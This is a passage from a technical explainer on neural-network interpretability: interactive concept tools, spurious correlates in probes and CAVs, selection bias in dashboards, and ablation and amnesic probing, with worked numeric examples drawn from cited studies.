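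The narrower claim that ConceptTracer's combination of methods is new, though interactive exploration is not, would be defensible. ConceptTracer combines labels assigned by people with neuron selectivity and a permutation test for every neuron-label pair. None of the other tools does this, and none was designed for tables of data. CAN, for example, relies on CLIP's estimates of what an image contains instead of human labels.

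### How good is the evidence that the tools help?

| Tool | Participants | Length | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptExplainer | 10 non-experts, plus sessions with 3 experts | 86 minutes on average for the non-experts | Mostly positive ratings, but some concepts made no sense to users |
| ConceptViz | 12 students who had taken part in language-model research | 80 minutes | Average ratings of 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5 |
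| ChannelExplorer | 9 graduate students | 60 minutes | Broad agreement on which classes and layers showed confusion |
| CAN | 3 people at the researchers' own institute | Interviews | Intuitive interface, mixed views on the hierarchy |
| Janik and Sankaran's demo | None | – | Simulation and example only |
| ConceptTracer | None | – | TabPFN example only |

These studies are small, and their participants are not typical users. Nine of ConceptExplainer's ten "non-experts" were computer science graduate students, although none had expertise in deep learning. *ChannelExplorer*'s abstract mentions "expert users", but only four of the nine participants were working with deep learning, and three came from fields outside computer science.

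The studies also mostly measured whether people liked the tools. In the ConceptViz study, participants had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a topic of their choice. The results are ratings and comments, so they don't show how often participants chose a good feature. Neither this study nor the ConceptExplainer study describes a comparison with another tool or a plain list of scores.

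High ratings are weak evidence that people reach correct conclusions. In the experiment with captioned photographs described earlier, people who misread saliency maps were still confident in their answers, and they might have rated the maps highly too.

Comments from ConceptExplainer's users show how easily an influence score can mislead. One asked why photographs of cabs were classified correctly although all the concepts had a negative influence on them. The influence measures how the class score would change with a small move towards the concept, not how high the score already is, so the score can be high even when every influence is negative. Huang and colleagues concede that the interface can't answer such questions.

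Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues came closer to testing performance. Their nine participants examined 25 images from five classes and looked for the classes the network confused and the layers where it did so. All nine pointed to a similar range of layers and agreed that the two shark species were the most easily confused classes. They split five to four on whether Persian cats or white sharks varied most within their own class. The agreement shows that people read the charts in much the same way, but not that they were right about the network, since the researchers did not expect any single correct answer.

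The most convincing successes are discoveries that anyone can check by looking at the data. A couple of participants in the ConceptExplainer study noticed, without prompting, that ImageNet contains pictures of tigers labelled "tiger cat". ChannelExplorer's developers found the same error because the tigers formed a separate cluster in the later layers. But these discoveries may be weak evidence that concept scores are useful. The ConceptExplainer participants found the error by looking through individual images, and a simple list of the classifier's mistakes would also have revealed it, because the network had classified some of these pictures as tigers.

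ChannelExplorer's developers also tested its ranking of channels without relying on anyone's opinion. They used the ranking to remove up to 74% of the channels in one layer of InceptionV3, and average precision only fell from 0.500 to 0.498. This would be stronger evidence for the ranking if removing the same number of channels at random clearly lowered precision more. On another network, they tried two automatic pruning methods, which also had similar precision after removing 40% of a layer's weights.

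A better test would use networks whose behaviour is known in advance, such as those trained on captioned photographs. Half the participants could use the interactive tool and the other half a sorted table of the same scores. The researchers could then compare how often each group identified what the network relied on, how long they took, and how confident they were when wrong.

### Why the pairs that stand out look weaker on new data

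A dashboard draws attention to the highest saliency scores, which tend to overstate the true association because a measured saliency depends partly on luck in which patients were chosen. The pairs at the top usually have both a strong association and good luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to new patients.

Suppose 1,000 neurons all have a true saliency of 0.20 for a diagnosis, and the measured values vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.04. This is about the noise to expect with 352 patients if the diagnosis and the neuron's firing each occur in 40% of them. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 1,000 measured values will be about 0.33 on average. An analyst who picks this neuron and measures it again on new patients should expect a saliency of 0.20.

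A significance test doesn't prevent this. The association in the example is real, so a small p-value is correct, but the association's strength and the neuron's apparent lead over the other 999 are both exaggerated.

In practice, true saliencies differ, so part of the lead is usually real. If the true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, the errors have standard deviation σ, and both follow normal distributions, a pair with a measured saliency of x has an expected saliency on new data of

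m + (x − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

With m = 0.10 and τ = σ = 0.04, a measured saliency of 0.30 should fall to about 0.20, which halves its distance from the average. With more patients, σ is smaller and the saliency falls less. The knee point has a high sum of two scores, so both are likely to be overestimates.

Analysts also make choices while browsing that no correction accounts for. ConceptTracer's p-values are corrected for all the pairs in one search, but not for an analyst who then tries another sample, a different list of concepts or a new way of extracting activations. Ten independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of at least one false positive, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one between them. One participant in the ConceptViz study said that steering sometimes took several attempts to produce a meaningful insight, and people remember and report the successful attempt.

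Selection can even be part of a tool's default settings. In ChannelExplorer's heat map, a channel that responds to every image of one class appears as a stripe. Its developers compared several ways of summarising and sorting the channels, and chose the ones that produced the most stripes as defaults. This makes class-specific channels easier to find, but users first see the network under the settings that make it look most orderly.

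### A readable label invites belief

Calling a neuron "the circulatory disease neuron" instead of "neuron 145, saliency 0.2" makes its link to the disease harder to doubt. Its firings on other inputs then start to look like noise instead of evidence against the name.

In ConceptViz, feature 983 in the SAE for layer 4 had the description "references to plants and plant-related topics". It responded to garden plants, but also strongly to "plant" in the sense of a factory. The feature apparently followed the word at least as much as the idea, which the description didn't reveal. In CAN, some neurons that responded to dogs had labels such as "Tyson", "Leo" and "Bailey". CAN's developers suspect that CLIP had learned from photographs with pets' names in the captions.

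Li and colleagues' ConceptViz has a chart that makes such errors easier to spot. It ranks sample texts by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely they match its description. A text that ranks high on activation but low on similarity, like the one about the factory, shows that the description leaves something out. A text that matches the description but hardly activates the feature suggests that the description is too broad. ConceptTracer could do something similar by listing, for each pair, the patients for whom the neuron's activation doesn't match the diagnosis.

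### Confirming a pair on new data

Janik and Sankaran compare their approach to exploratory data analysis, which suggests hypotheses but can't verify them. The usual remedy is to keep some data back for a separate test. With hospital records, the procedure could look like this:

1. Before opening the dashboard, divide the *patients* into two groups. Dividing visits instead could put the same person in both groups.
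2. Browse the first group freely, with any settings.
3. Write down the chosen neuron and diagnosis, the measure and the smallest saliency that would still be interesting.
4. Calculate the saliency and neuron selectivity for this pair in the second group, and shuffle the labels there to get p-values.
5. Report the scores from the second group as the result.

Testing a neuron chosen in advance on new data can confirm weak but real associations. In the example of 100 patients, the neuron's saliency of 0.083 for concept B was unremarkable in a search of thousands of neurons. If the analyst chose that neuron in advance, the same result among 100 new patients would be good evidence of an association.

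TabPFN's activations depend on the table of past patients it receives, so the analyst should first keep this table fixed and add the new patients only as rows to predict. Otherwise, a lower score could mean either that the original score was due to chance or that the network now processes the data differently. After this first test, the analyst can repeat it with a different table to see whether the neuron keeps its role.

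However, this leaves less data for browsing. A diagnosis with 100 cases, the minimum in the April study, would have only about 50 in each group. This matters little for common diagnoses, because the benchmark's test set alone contains 88,287 visits, many of which an analyst could set aside.

The second group also provides a valid test only once. If the first pair fails and the analyst keeps trying others, the second group becomes part of the search. An analyst who wants to test ten pairs should choose all ten beforehand and correct for ten tests, which is a much smaller correction than one for 3 million.

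## Does a probe detect the concept or something that occurs with it?

Take 100 photographs, 50 of which show a car. Cars are usually on roads, so a road appears in 40 of these 50 and in only 10 of the others:

| | Car | No car |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 40 | 10 |
| No road | 10 | 40 |

A neuron that fires only for roads is 80% accurate as a car detector. It carries 0.28 bits of information about cars, and because both entropies are 1 bit, its saliency is also 0.28. But the neuron always fires for the 50 photographs with a road and never fires for the other 50, so within either group it carries no information about which photographs show a car.

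Most of the checks described so far would miss this. Shuffling the labels would only confirm that the association is far too strong to be chance. The neuron would be just as accurate on new photographs from the same source. A control task wouldn't reveal the problem, since no probe has memorised anything. A restricted shuffle would reveal it, but only if someone had thought to label the roads.

The road is a spurious correlate, a feature that predicts a concept's label in the data without being part of the concept. Concept alignment is the degree to which a probe or CAV captures the intended concept and not its correlates.

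### Probes that never received an example of the concept

How much accuracy can a probe get from correlates alone? Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this on a late layer of ResNet50, using photographs from Broden, the labelled collection behind Network Dissection. They chose 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For "horse", the procedure was:

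1. Train an ordinary linear probe on 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run the probe on more photographs without horses, and keep 50 that it wrongly classifies as "horse".
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from the horseless photographs of step 1.
4. Test both probes on the same new photographs, half of which show a horse.

The second probe's training set contains no horses. Even so, across the 148 concepts, such probes were 74% accurate on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The second probe's CAV, called a "false-positive CAV", also pointed in a similar direction to the ordinary probe's CAV. Their average cosine similarity was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

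This is strong evidence that accuracy can't establish concept alignment. The similarity of 0.62 is harder to interpret because the procedure itself produces part of it. The first probe selects the false positives, so they share whatever it responds to, and both probes use the same negatives.

Some of the shared features belong to the object rather than the background. The false positives for "dog" suggested that the probe responded to features of living animals in general. A probe that can't distinguish dogs from other animals is imprecise, but fur and legs are more closely related to the concept of a dog than a lawn is.

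Such results are likely because the layer has far more neurons than there were training photographs. All 148 ordinary probes classified their training photographs perfectly. But countless directions in such a large space can separate 50 photographs from 50 others, and the one that represents horses fits the training labels no better than the rest.

### New backgrounds for old objects

The false-positive probes show only what correlates could contribute. To measure how much an ordinary probe depends on them, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with random images that did not contain the concept. They call a probe's accuracy on these altered photographs its hard accuracy. For ordinary probes, accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.55, barely above chance.

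The probes depend heavily on background, but they can still detect the object when their hard accuracy is near 0.5. For example, a probe might add 1 point for a car and 1 point for a road, and answer "car" when the total is above 1.5. On the 100 photographs above, it would be 90% accurate. If every road disappeared, each car would score 1 and everything else 0, so the probe would never answer "car" and its accuracy would fall to 50%. A cut-off between 0 and 1 would make it perfectly accurate, because every car would still score higher than everything else. Measuring AUC as well would show how much of the loss comes from the cut-off.

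Another of the study's results suggests that the CAVs did capture part of the concept. ResNet50 distinguishes more than 100 dog breeds, so a direction for "dog" should raise their scores more than those of other classes. TCAV scores for "dog" averaged about 0.7 for the breeds and were close to 0.5 for most other classes, whichever method produced the CAV. But at several other late layers, the breeds did not stand out. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the CAVs align poorly with the concept there, since concepts usually become easier to separate in later layers. The common practice of choosing the layer with the most accurate probe may therefore give a worse CAV.

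### Which parts of the image raise the score?

A concept localization map can show what a probe responds to. In a convolutional layer, one can make this map by splitting the probe's score, w·a + b, by position in the grid. The value at each position is the weighted sum of the activations there plus an equal share of the offset b, so the values add up exactly to the probe's score.

Maps for "car" often highlighted wheels and stretches of road. Maps for "building" often highlighted the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Other ways of visualising the CAV did not easily reveal these patterns. However, late in a network, each position in the grid receives input from a large part of the photograph, so a high value on the road may partly reflect the car next to it.

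Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also turned the idea into numbers. Besides hard accuracy, they propose two main measures of alignment:

- The *segmentation score* is the share of the map's positive contributions that fall inside the object's outline. If a car contributes 1 point and the road 3, the score is 0.25.
- *Augmentation robustness* measures how little the CAV responds to changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the photograph, removing its colour or replacing the background. If such a change moves the activations by Δa and the CAV v has length 1, the robustness is 1 − |v·Δa|/‖Δa‖, averaged over photographs.

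Neither the segmentation score nor robustness is easy to interpret alone. If a probe's positive contributions were spread evenly over the image, its segmentation score would equal the object's share of the area, so a score of 0.16 could be good for a cup and bad for a building. Robustness is high for almost any direction, because nearly all directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to one another. In a layer of 100,000 neurons, a random direction would have a robustness of about 0.997, higher than that of nearly every CAV in the study. Hard accuracy is the most informative of the three measures because a random direction can't do well on it.

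### Which probes were better aligned?

The study compared several ways of obtaining a CAV. A "pooled" probe uses one weight per channel at every position, so it can't treat a wheel on the left differently from a wheel on the right.

| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
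| Pooled classifier | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Pooled segmentation probe | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |
| Pooled mixture of the two | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 |

Pooling improved all three scores with almost no downside. A probe trained on pooled activations has far fewer weights to learn, so it is less likely to fit accidental patterns. Pooling discards position, however, so it would be a bad choice for a concept such as "on the left".

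A segmentation probe learns to predict where the object appears in a photograph, rather than whether the photograph contains it. Segmentation probes had the highest hard accuracy, but they require someone to outline the object in the training photographs. They also responded more to texture than to shape. For "car", they responded mostly to shiny metal, and their ordinary accuracy was lower. The mixture, which averages the two CAVs, is the best compromise if outlines are available. Even the highest hard accuracy, 0.607, is much closer to guessing than to reliable detection.

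The difference of means did worst on hard accuracy, probably because any imbalance in the examples shifts it, as with the cat texts earlier. In the car example, suppose neuron 1 is 1 when there is a car and 0 otherwise, and neuron 2 does the same for a road. The average activations are (1, 0.8) with a car and (0, 0.2) without one, so the difference is (1, 0.6), which gives the road neuron more than half the weight of the car neuron. A support vector machine finds (1, 0), because the 10 cars without a road and the 10 roads without a car show that only neuron 1 matters.

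This qualifies Pahde and colleagues' recommendation to use the difference of means when the direction itself matters. In their experiments, they added most of the concepts to the images artificially, so few other things regularly occurred with those concepts. Objects in ordinary photographs regularly appear with many other things. Collecting more photographs doesn't fix this for the difference of means, because the few that show an object without the things that usually accompany it barely change the average. But classifiers became more accurate with more training data, on both the original and the altered photographs.

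These results come from one image classifier and mainly one of its layers. They also cover only objects with outlines, and it is unclear how to apply the segmentation score to concepts such as "heart failure" or "past tense". Pasted backgrounds create unnatural edges and scenes absent from the network's training data, which may disturb its activations even if the probe is well aligned. Part of the drop in hard accuracy could therefore come from the network rather than the probe.

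### When one CAV represents two concepts

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call a CAV entangled if it also separates examples of another concept from non-examples. They studied this with artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, and trained a network on each of three versions of the dataset:

| How red and triangles occur | Similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" |
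|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely | No positive similarity |
| Only triangles can be red | Slightly positive |
| Red and triangles always occur together | Almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

They also found that CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often point partly away from each other. A shape that is red can't be blue or green, so the CAV for "red" also represents "not blue" and "not green".

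Entanglement can make a TCAV score misleading. In the dataset where only triangles could be red, one class consisted of images with striped triangles of any colour. "Red" still had a high TCAV score for this class. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle, including those that were not red. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably did not use colour, and that "red" scored highly only because its CAV partly represented "triangle".

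That explanation is plausible, but the perfect score doesn't prove it. In this dataset, anything red was a triangle, so the network could treat redness as additional evidence of a triangle without making a mistake. It would still have to recognise triangles in other colours by their shape. Red striped squares, which the dataset excluded, would be a better test. If the network mistook them for striped triangles, it would be using colour.

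The choice of negative examples can also entangle CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and made CAVs for signs that doctors look for. With random photographs as negatives, the probes were only 50% to 65% accurate. With photographs that lacked the sign, they were 60% to 75% accurate, but the CAVs for opposite signs became similar. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" was positively similar only to the one for "irregular vascular structures". This is probably because both probes had the same negatives, photographs without such structures, so both could succeed by detecting any visible blood vessels. Comparing regular structures directly with irregular ones would remove that shortcut.

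Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores, even though the TCAV scores looked reasonable. Irregular signs had high scores for the malignant class, as a doctor would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. Someone who had looked only at the TCAV scores would probably have accepted them, because people rarely inspect the CAVs when the results are plausible.

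A CAV can also encode position. If every example of "striped" has the stripes on the left, the CAV may represent "striped on the left". In the melanoma study, the CAV for dark borders responded mainly to the top of the photograph. Randomly flipping the training photographs made the probe more accurate, but most of the imbalance between top and bottom remained.

The same difficulty arises with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found that probes could predict many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations. These concepts became predictable at around the time the network's knowledge of openings was developing fastest.

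The researchers themselves discuss the challenges of probing, and both Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues and Nicolson and colleagues cite their study when discussing correlated concepts. For example, a player with more pieces usually wins, and AlphaZero's network estimates who will win. A probe for "more pieces" could therefore do well by reading that estimate. Testing the probe on positions where the player with more pieces is losing would show which of the two it detects. Without such tests, the results show that human concepts can be predicted from the activations, but not that the network represents each concept separately.

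### Correlates in language

A probe trained on text can detect the topic, the source or the wording instead of the concept. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) trained probes to estimate how well language learners write. It used seven language models and 6,049 texts from nine collections in seven languages, each labelled with a level from beginner to advanced. It measured the probes' agreement with the labels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalises an error by the square of its size.

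The probes' average agreement was 0.59 when the training and test texts came from the same nine collections, but it fell to 0.38 when the researchers tested the probes on a collection left out of training. Agreement for a simple model that used only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words fell from 0.45 to 0.34, so the probes' lead over this model shrank from 0.14 to 0.04.

A probe can use a text's language or topic as a shortcut to its level. Of the 806 Italian texts, 775 had one of two neighbouring levels, so a probe that recognises Italian can guess the level of nearly all of them to within a step. In one English collection, every learner answered the same question and the writing was mostly upper-intermediate or advanced, so a probe can estimate the level by recognising the topic.

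Some of the drop may be due to differences in how the collections assigned levels, which ranged from averaging three raters' scores to using the level of the learner's course. Even a perfect measure of proficiency wouldn't fully agree with all of them. Kappa also tends to be lower when the levels span a narrow range, as they do within the Italian collection. The results are good evidence that the probes don't measure proficiency independently of the source, but they don't prove that the models lack a source-independent representation of it.

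A probe for harmful requests may similarly detect alarming words rather than harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests for this by training probes on four language models with 450 prompts designed to make keywords unreliable, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" paired with "How can I kill a person?". On prompt types left out of training, the probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so they were clearly detecting more than alarming words.

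On prompts from another source, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's fell to 0.64. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged:

- 59% to 81% of harmful prompts,
- 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but were not, and
- 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions.

The probes therefore respond partly to whether a request *sounds* harmful. For one of the four models, the probe outperformed the text classifier by only 0.03. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which Tsatsos summarises, found that simple word counts did as well as probes and that both failed on new kinds of data.

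We can't tell from these errors whether the probe or the language model is at fault. The model may represent the difference between harmful and merely alarming requests in a way the probe missed, or it may not represent the difference well at that layer. Training a new probe on the prompts that caused the errors could help distinguish these explanations. The labels are also imperfect, since they come from the benchmark's own moderation process.

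Wording is an especially persistent correlate of meaning. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared a text's activations with those of a paraphrase and those of a distractor that shared many words with the text but had a different meaning. The distractor was sometimes closer to the original than the paraphrase was at every depth of the models, so moving a probe to a later layer is unlikely to eliminate the influence of wording. Even models trained to compare meanings did poorly when the distractor changed only a colour, a size or who did what to whom.

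### Matching the examples

The most direct remedy is to make the correlate equally common with and without the concept. From the 100 photographs, one could take 10 each of cars on roads, cars elsewhere, empty roads, and scenes with neither. In this sample, predicting cars from the road neuron is right half the time, and the neuron carries 0 bits of information about them.

This discards 60 of the 100 photographs, because the rarest combinations limit the size of the set. Another option is to collect hard negatives, which resemble examples of the concept but lack it, such as empty roads. An ordinary probe's false positives are good candidates, since these are the examples it currently misclassifies as containing the concept.

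But matching only removes the correlates someone has thought of. Tsatsos matched the harmful and harmless training prompts on their use of alarming words, and the probes still flagged many harmless requests from outside that set. Even within the matched set, the text classifier reached an AUC of 0.73, so the wording still partly predicted which requests were harmful.

### Measuring within groups

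If the correlate has labels, one can keep all the photographs and, as in a restricted shuffle, treat those with a road and those without separately. The weighted average of the mutual information in the two groups is called conditional mutual information. Compare the road neuron with a second neuron, which fires for 80% of photographs with a car and 20% of those without, whether or not there is a road:

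| Neuron | Information about cars, all photographs | Average within the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fires for roads | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |
| Fires for cars, with 20% errors | 0.28 bits | 0.18 bits |

The two neurons have the same saliency for "car", but only one carries information about cars beyond what the presence of a road provides. Its score also drops when measured within groups, because knowing whether there is a road already removes some of the uncertainty about cars.

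Accuracy alone would not distinguish the car neuron from the road neuron. Of the 50 photographs with a road, 40 show a car, so the road neuron, which fires for all 50, is right about whether there is a car 80% of the time. The car neuron is also right 80% of the time, but its AUC within this group is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the road neuron.

With several correlates, the groups quickly become too small. Ten yes-or-no correlates produce 1,024 combinations, more than ten times the number of photographs. Labelling errors also weaken the method. If a labeller overlooks some roads, the group "without a road" still contains roads, and the road neuron will seem to carry information about cars in that group.

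Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correlate. Wheels could count, since a car without wheels is still a car, but a probe that detects wheels seems much closer to the concept than one that detects roads. Evaluating the probe only on examples with wheels, or only on examples without them, may remove part of what people mean by "car".

### Projecting the correlate out

Another approach edits the CAV itself. If v is the CAV for "car" and u is a direction of length 1 for the correlate, one can subtract the part of v that lies along u:

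v_new = v − (v·u)u

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this with their false-positive CAVs. They then generated images that strongly activated the edited CAVs. For "car", vegetation and road became much less prominent, and most of the other images also became clearer. The clearer images are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the edited CAVs are well aligned.

The result depends on having a direction that represents only the correlate. In the example with one neuron for cars and one for roads, the difference of means for "car" is (1, 0.6). Subtracting its component along the road direction, (0, 1), leaves (1, 0), the car direction.

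In practice, however, one has to estimate the road direction from the same photographs. The difference of means for "road" is (0.6, 1), because roads and cars tend to appear together. Projecting this out leaves a direction proportional to (1, −0.6). In the edited CAV, a road counts as evidence against a car, just as strongly as it counted in favour before. The same could happen with a false-positive CAV, which may contain features that belong to the concept.

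### Testing on different data

Researchers can use new backgrounds, new collections of essays or new sources of prompts to test whether a probe still works when the usual correlates change. These tests can reveal that a probe depends on correlates nobody has labelled, but they don't fix the probe.

A failure has several possible explanations, though, and one is that the cut-off no longer fits the new data. Tsatsos set a cut-off that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in the original set but only 19% to 34% of those in the new one. The AUC also fell, so the cut-off was not the whole problem, but accuracy at a fixed cut-off would have exaggerated the failure.

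A less obvious explanation is superposition. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, show that a linear probe can be perfect on the combinations of concepts in its training data and still fail on new ones. Suppose a network stores three concepts in two neurons, with "car" along (1, 0), "road" along (0, 1) and "beach" along (−1, −1):

| Photograph | Activations | Neuron 1 above 0.5? | Car? |
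|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a road | (1, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Car in a garage | (1, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Empty road | (0, 1) | No | No |
| Empty beach | (−1, −1) | No | No |
| Empty garage | (0, 0) | No | No |
| **New:** car on a beach | (0, −1) | No | Yes |

A probe that reads only neuron 1 classifies the first five photographs correctly but misses the car on the beach. Its direction is exactly the one in which the network stores "car", and it does not use neuron 2, where the network stores "road". It fails because "beach" lowers neuron 1 and no training photograph showed a car on a beach. Someone who saw only the test result might wrongly conclude that the probe had learned to detect roads.

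Here another linear probe would classify all six photographs correctly, so adding cars on beaches to the training data would solve the problem. With more concepts, the boundary between "car" and "no car" can become curved, and then no linear probe can separate the two correctly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if a layer stores a million concepts, with 100 active at once, linear probes need about 20,000 neurons, while the best non-linear methods need only about 920. By these estimates, which ignore constant factors, the roughly 4,000 neurons per layer in a typical language model would be enough for the non-linear methods but too few for linear probes.

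For each input, they instead look for a small set of concepts that accounts for the activations. In simulations, this worked almost perfectly on new combinations of concepts when the method had the true concept directions. However, neither method they tried for learning the directions worked well with many concepts.

A detector can pass a test for one misleading cue and still depend on another. For example, testing a horse detector on beaches as well as in fields checks whether it depends on the scenery. A detector that passes may still depend on riders if most of the horses in both sets of images have one.

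### Concepts that always occur together

All four remedies rely on examples that contain either the concept or its correlate, but not both. In the original 100 photographs, these are the 10 cars without a road and the 10 roads without a car. A different set might have no such examples, with 50 photographs showing a car on a road and the other 50 showing neither.

If cars and roads always appear together in the photographs, the labels for "car" and "road" are identical and no score can distinguish the two concepts. The remedies fail too. Matching the examples is impossible without photographs of empty roads. Within the photographs that show roads, there is nothing to predict, because they all show cars. The two CAVs are the same, so projecting one out of the other leaves zero. New photographs help only if some of them show just one of the two.

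In principle, a few exceptions are enough to tell whether a probe detects the concept or something that occurs with it, but the conclusion then depends entirely on those exceptions. If two of the 50 cars are off the road, adding a thousand photographs of cars on roads doesn't help show whether the probe detects cars or roads.

Sometimes researchers can create the missing combinations. For the network that had only seen red triangles, they could draw a red square and a blue triangle. If a neuron fires for the square but not the triangle, it responds to colour rather than shape. If it fires weakly for both, the network may never have separated the two concepts, since its training didn't require it to.

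Other pairs of properties can't be separated even in a drawing. Every polygon with three sides also has three angles, so no image could show which of the two a neuron responds to.

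## Does the network use the information that a probe finds?

A probe can correctly detect a concept that the network doesn't use. Suppose one neuron in an image classifier fires for cars and nothing else, but every weight from it to the next layer is zero. A probe on this neuron would detect cars perfectly, yet removing the neuron wouldn't change the network's outputs. Weights of exactly zero are unusual, but Barez and colleagues point out that activations can also contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

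### Networks that encode what they don't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They then probed the networks for a property that couldn't help with the task: the tense of the main verb, whether its subject was singular or plural, or whether its object was.

For tense, they kept only the sentence pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, 69,652 of 392,702. If every verb is in the past tense, tense can't help to distinguish an implication from a contradiction. For comparison, they trained other networks on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. These are the probe accuracies for one of the four network types, where guessing would give 50%:

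| Property | Property varies in training | Property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

For all four types, the two accuracies were within 2.7 points of each other, so the probe's accuracy hardly depended on whether the property could help with the task.

Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which were pretrained on a large collection of text. In a separate comparison, starting from random embeddings lowered the accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. Varying tense in training made little difference with random embeddings either.

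A simpler experiment suggests that networks keep useless information when they have spare capacity. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c, which did not affect the answer, into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the c well above chance. They were less accurate on networks with smaller layers, although those networks did the task about equally well.

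None of this proves that the networks trained on mixed tenses ignored tense. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

### Removing a neuron

The simplest intervention is ablation, which fixes a neuron's activation at a constant, usually zero. If the output gets worse, the network depended on the neuron in some way. If it doesn't, the network didn't need the neuron on the inputs tested. Neither result settles whether the network uses the *concept* that the neuron responds to.

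Suppose a network computes a patient's risk score by doubling a neuron's activation and adding some other terms. If the activation is 5.2 for patients with heart failure and 5.0 for everyone else, heart failure raises the score by 0.4, but setting the neuron to zero lowers everyone's score by at least 10. Any later step that uses the score then receives values that never occurred in training, and the resulting errors have little to do with heart failure. Using the neuron's average activation instead of zero avoids most of this problem. However, if the neuron responds to several concepts, any errors still can't be attributed to one of them.

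Removing a neuron can have no effect even when the network uses the information it carries, because another neuron may act as a backup. If two neurons both fire for heart failure and the next layer uses whichever activation is larger, removing either one changes nothing. Someone who tests neurons one at a time will wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use information about heart failure. Testing pairs would reveal the backup, but the 4,608 neurons in the April version of TabPFN form more than 10 million pairs.

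### Do networks need their selective neurons?

Ablation can also test whether the neurons that respond most specifically to one class matter most. This specificity is usually measured with the class selectivity index, (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ₂ is its average over all other classes. The index is the CCMAS score from the monarch butterfly example, calculated for the neuron's most activating class. For a neuron whose activations are never negative, it is 0 if the neuron responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

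Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, removed units from image classifiers and found that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicted how much the unit mattered. They also found that batch normalization reduces class selectivity, which fits Bau and colleagues' finding that batch normalization reduced the number of concept detectors.

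The poor prediction is less surprising given the formula. A neuron with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 has a class selectivity of 0.8, while one with averages of 6 and 4 has a selectivity of only 0.2. But if the next layer gives both the same weight, the second neuron contributes more to recognising the class, because its averages differ by 2 rather than 0.8. The index also ignores the weights, which may be zero.

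Removing units from a finished network can't show whether it needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training itself, adding a term that either penalised or rewarded class selectivity:

- In ResNet18, trained on small photographs from Tiny ImageNet, reducing class selectivity *raised* test accuracy by over 2%.
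- In ResNet20, trained on the CIFAR10 images, they could reduce it by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%.
- Increasing it significantly lowered accuracy in every model and dataset they tested.

An image classifier can work well with few selective neurons, perhaps because combinations of neurons carry the information instead. But an existing network may still use its selective neurons, since a network trained to avoid them is a different network.

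The objection to ranking neurons by selectivity also applies to diagnoses in TabPFN, although the numbers don't. ConceptTracer's formula doesn't include what the next layer does with a neuron's output, so a high rank is a reason to test the neuron but isn't evidence that the network relies on it.

### Erasing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a concept from a whole layer rather than from one neuron. If h is the list of activations and w the probe's weights, they replace h with

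h − [(h·w)/(w·w)] w

This applies to the activations the same projection that removed a correlate from a CAV in the previous section. Afterwards, the weighted sum h·w is zero for every input, so the probe can't distinguish between inputs. Because another direction may still predict the concept, the procedure trains a new probe on the projected activations, erases its direction too, and repeats until a new probe is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

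The six texts with and without a cat show how this can remove too much. The classifier's direction was (1, −1). Erasing it moves the text with a cat and a happiness of 2 from (3, 2) to (2.5, 2.5), and leaves the text without a cat at (2, 2). All six texts now lie on one line:

| Happiness | Without a cat | With a cat |
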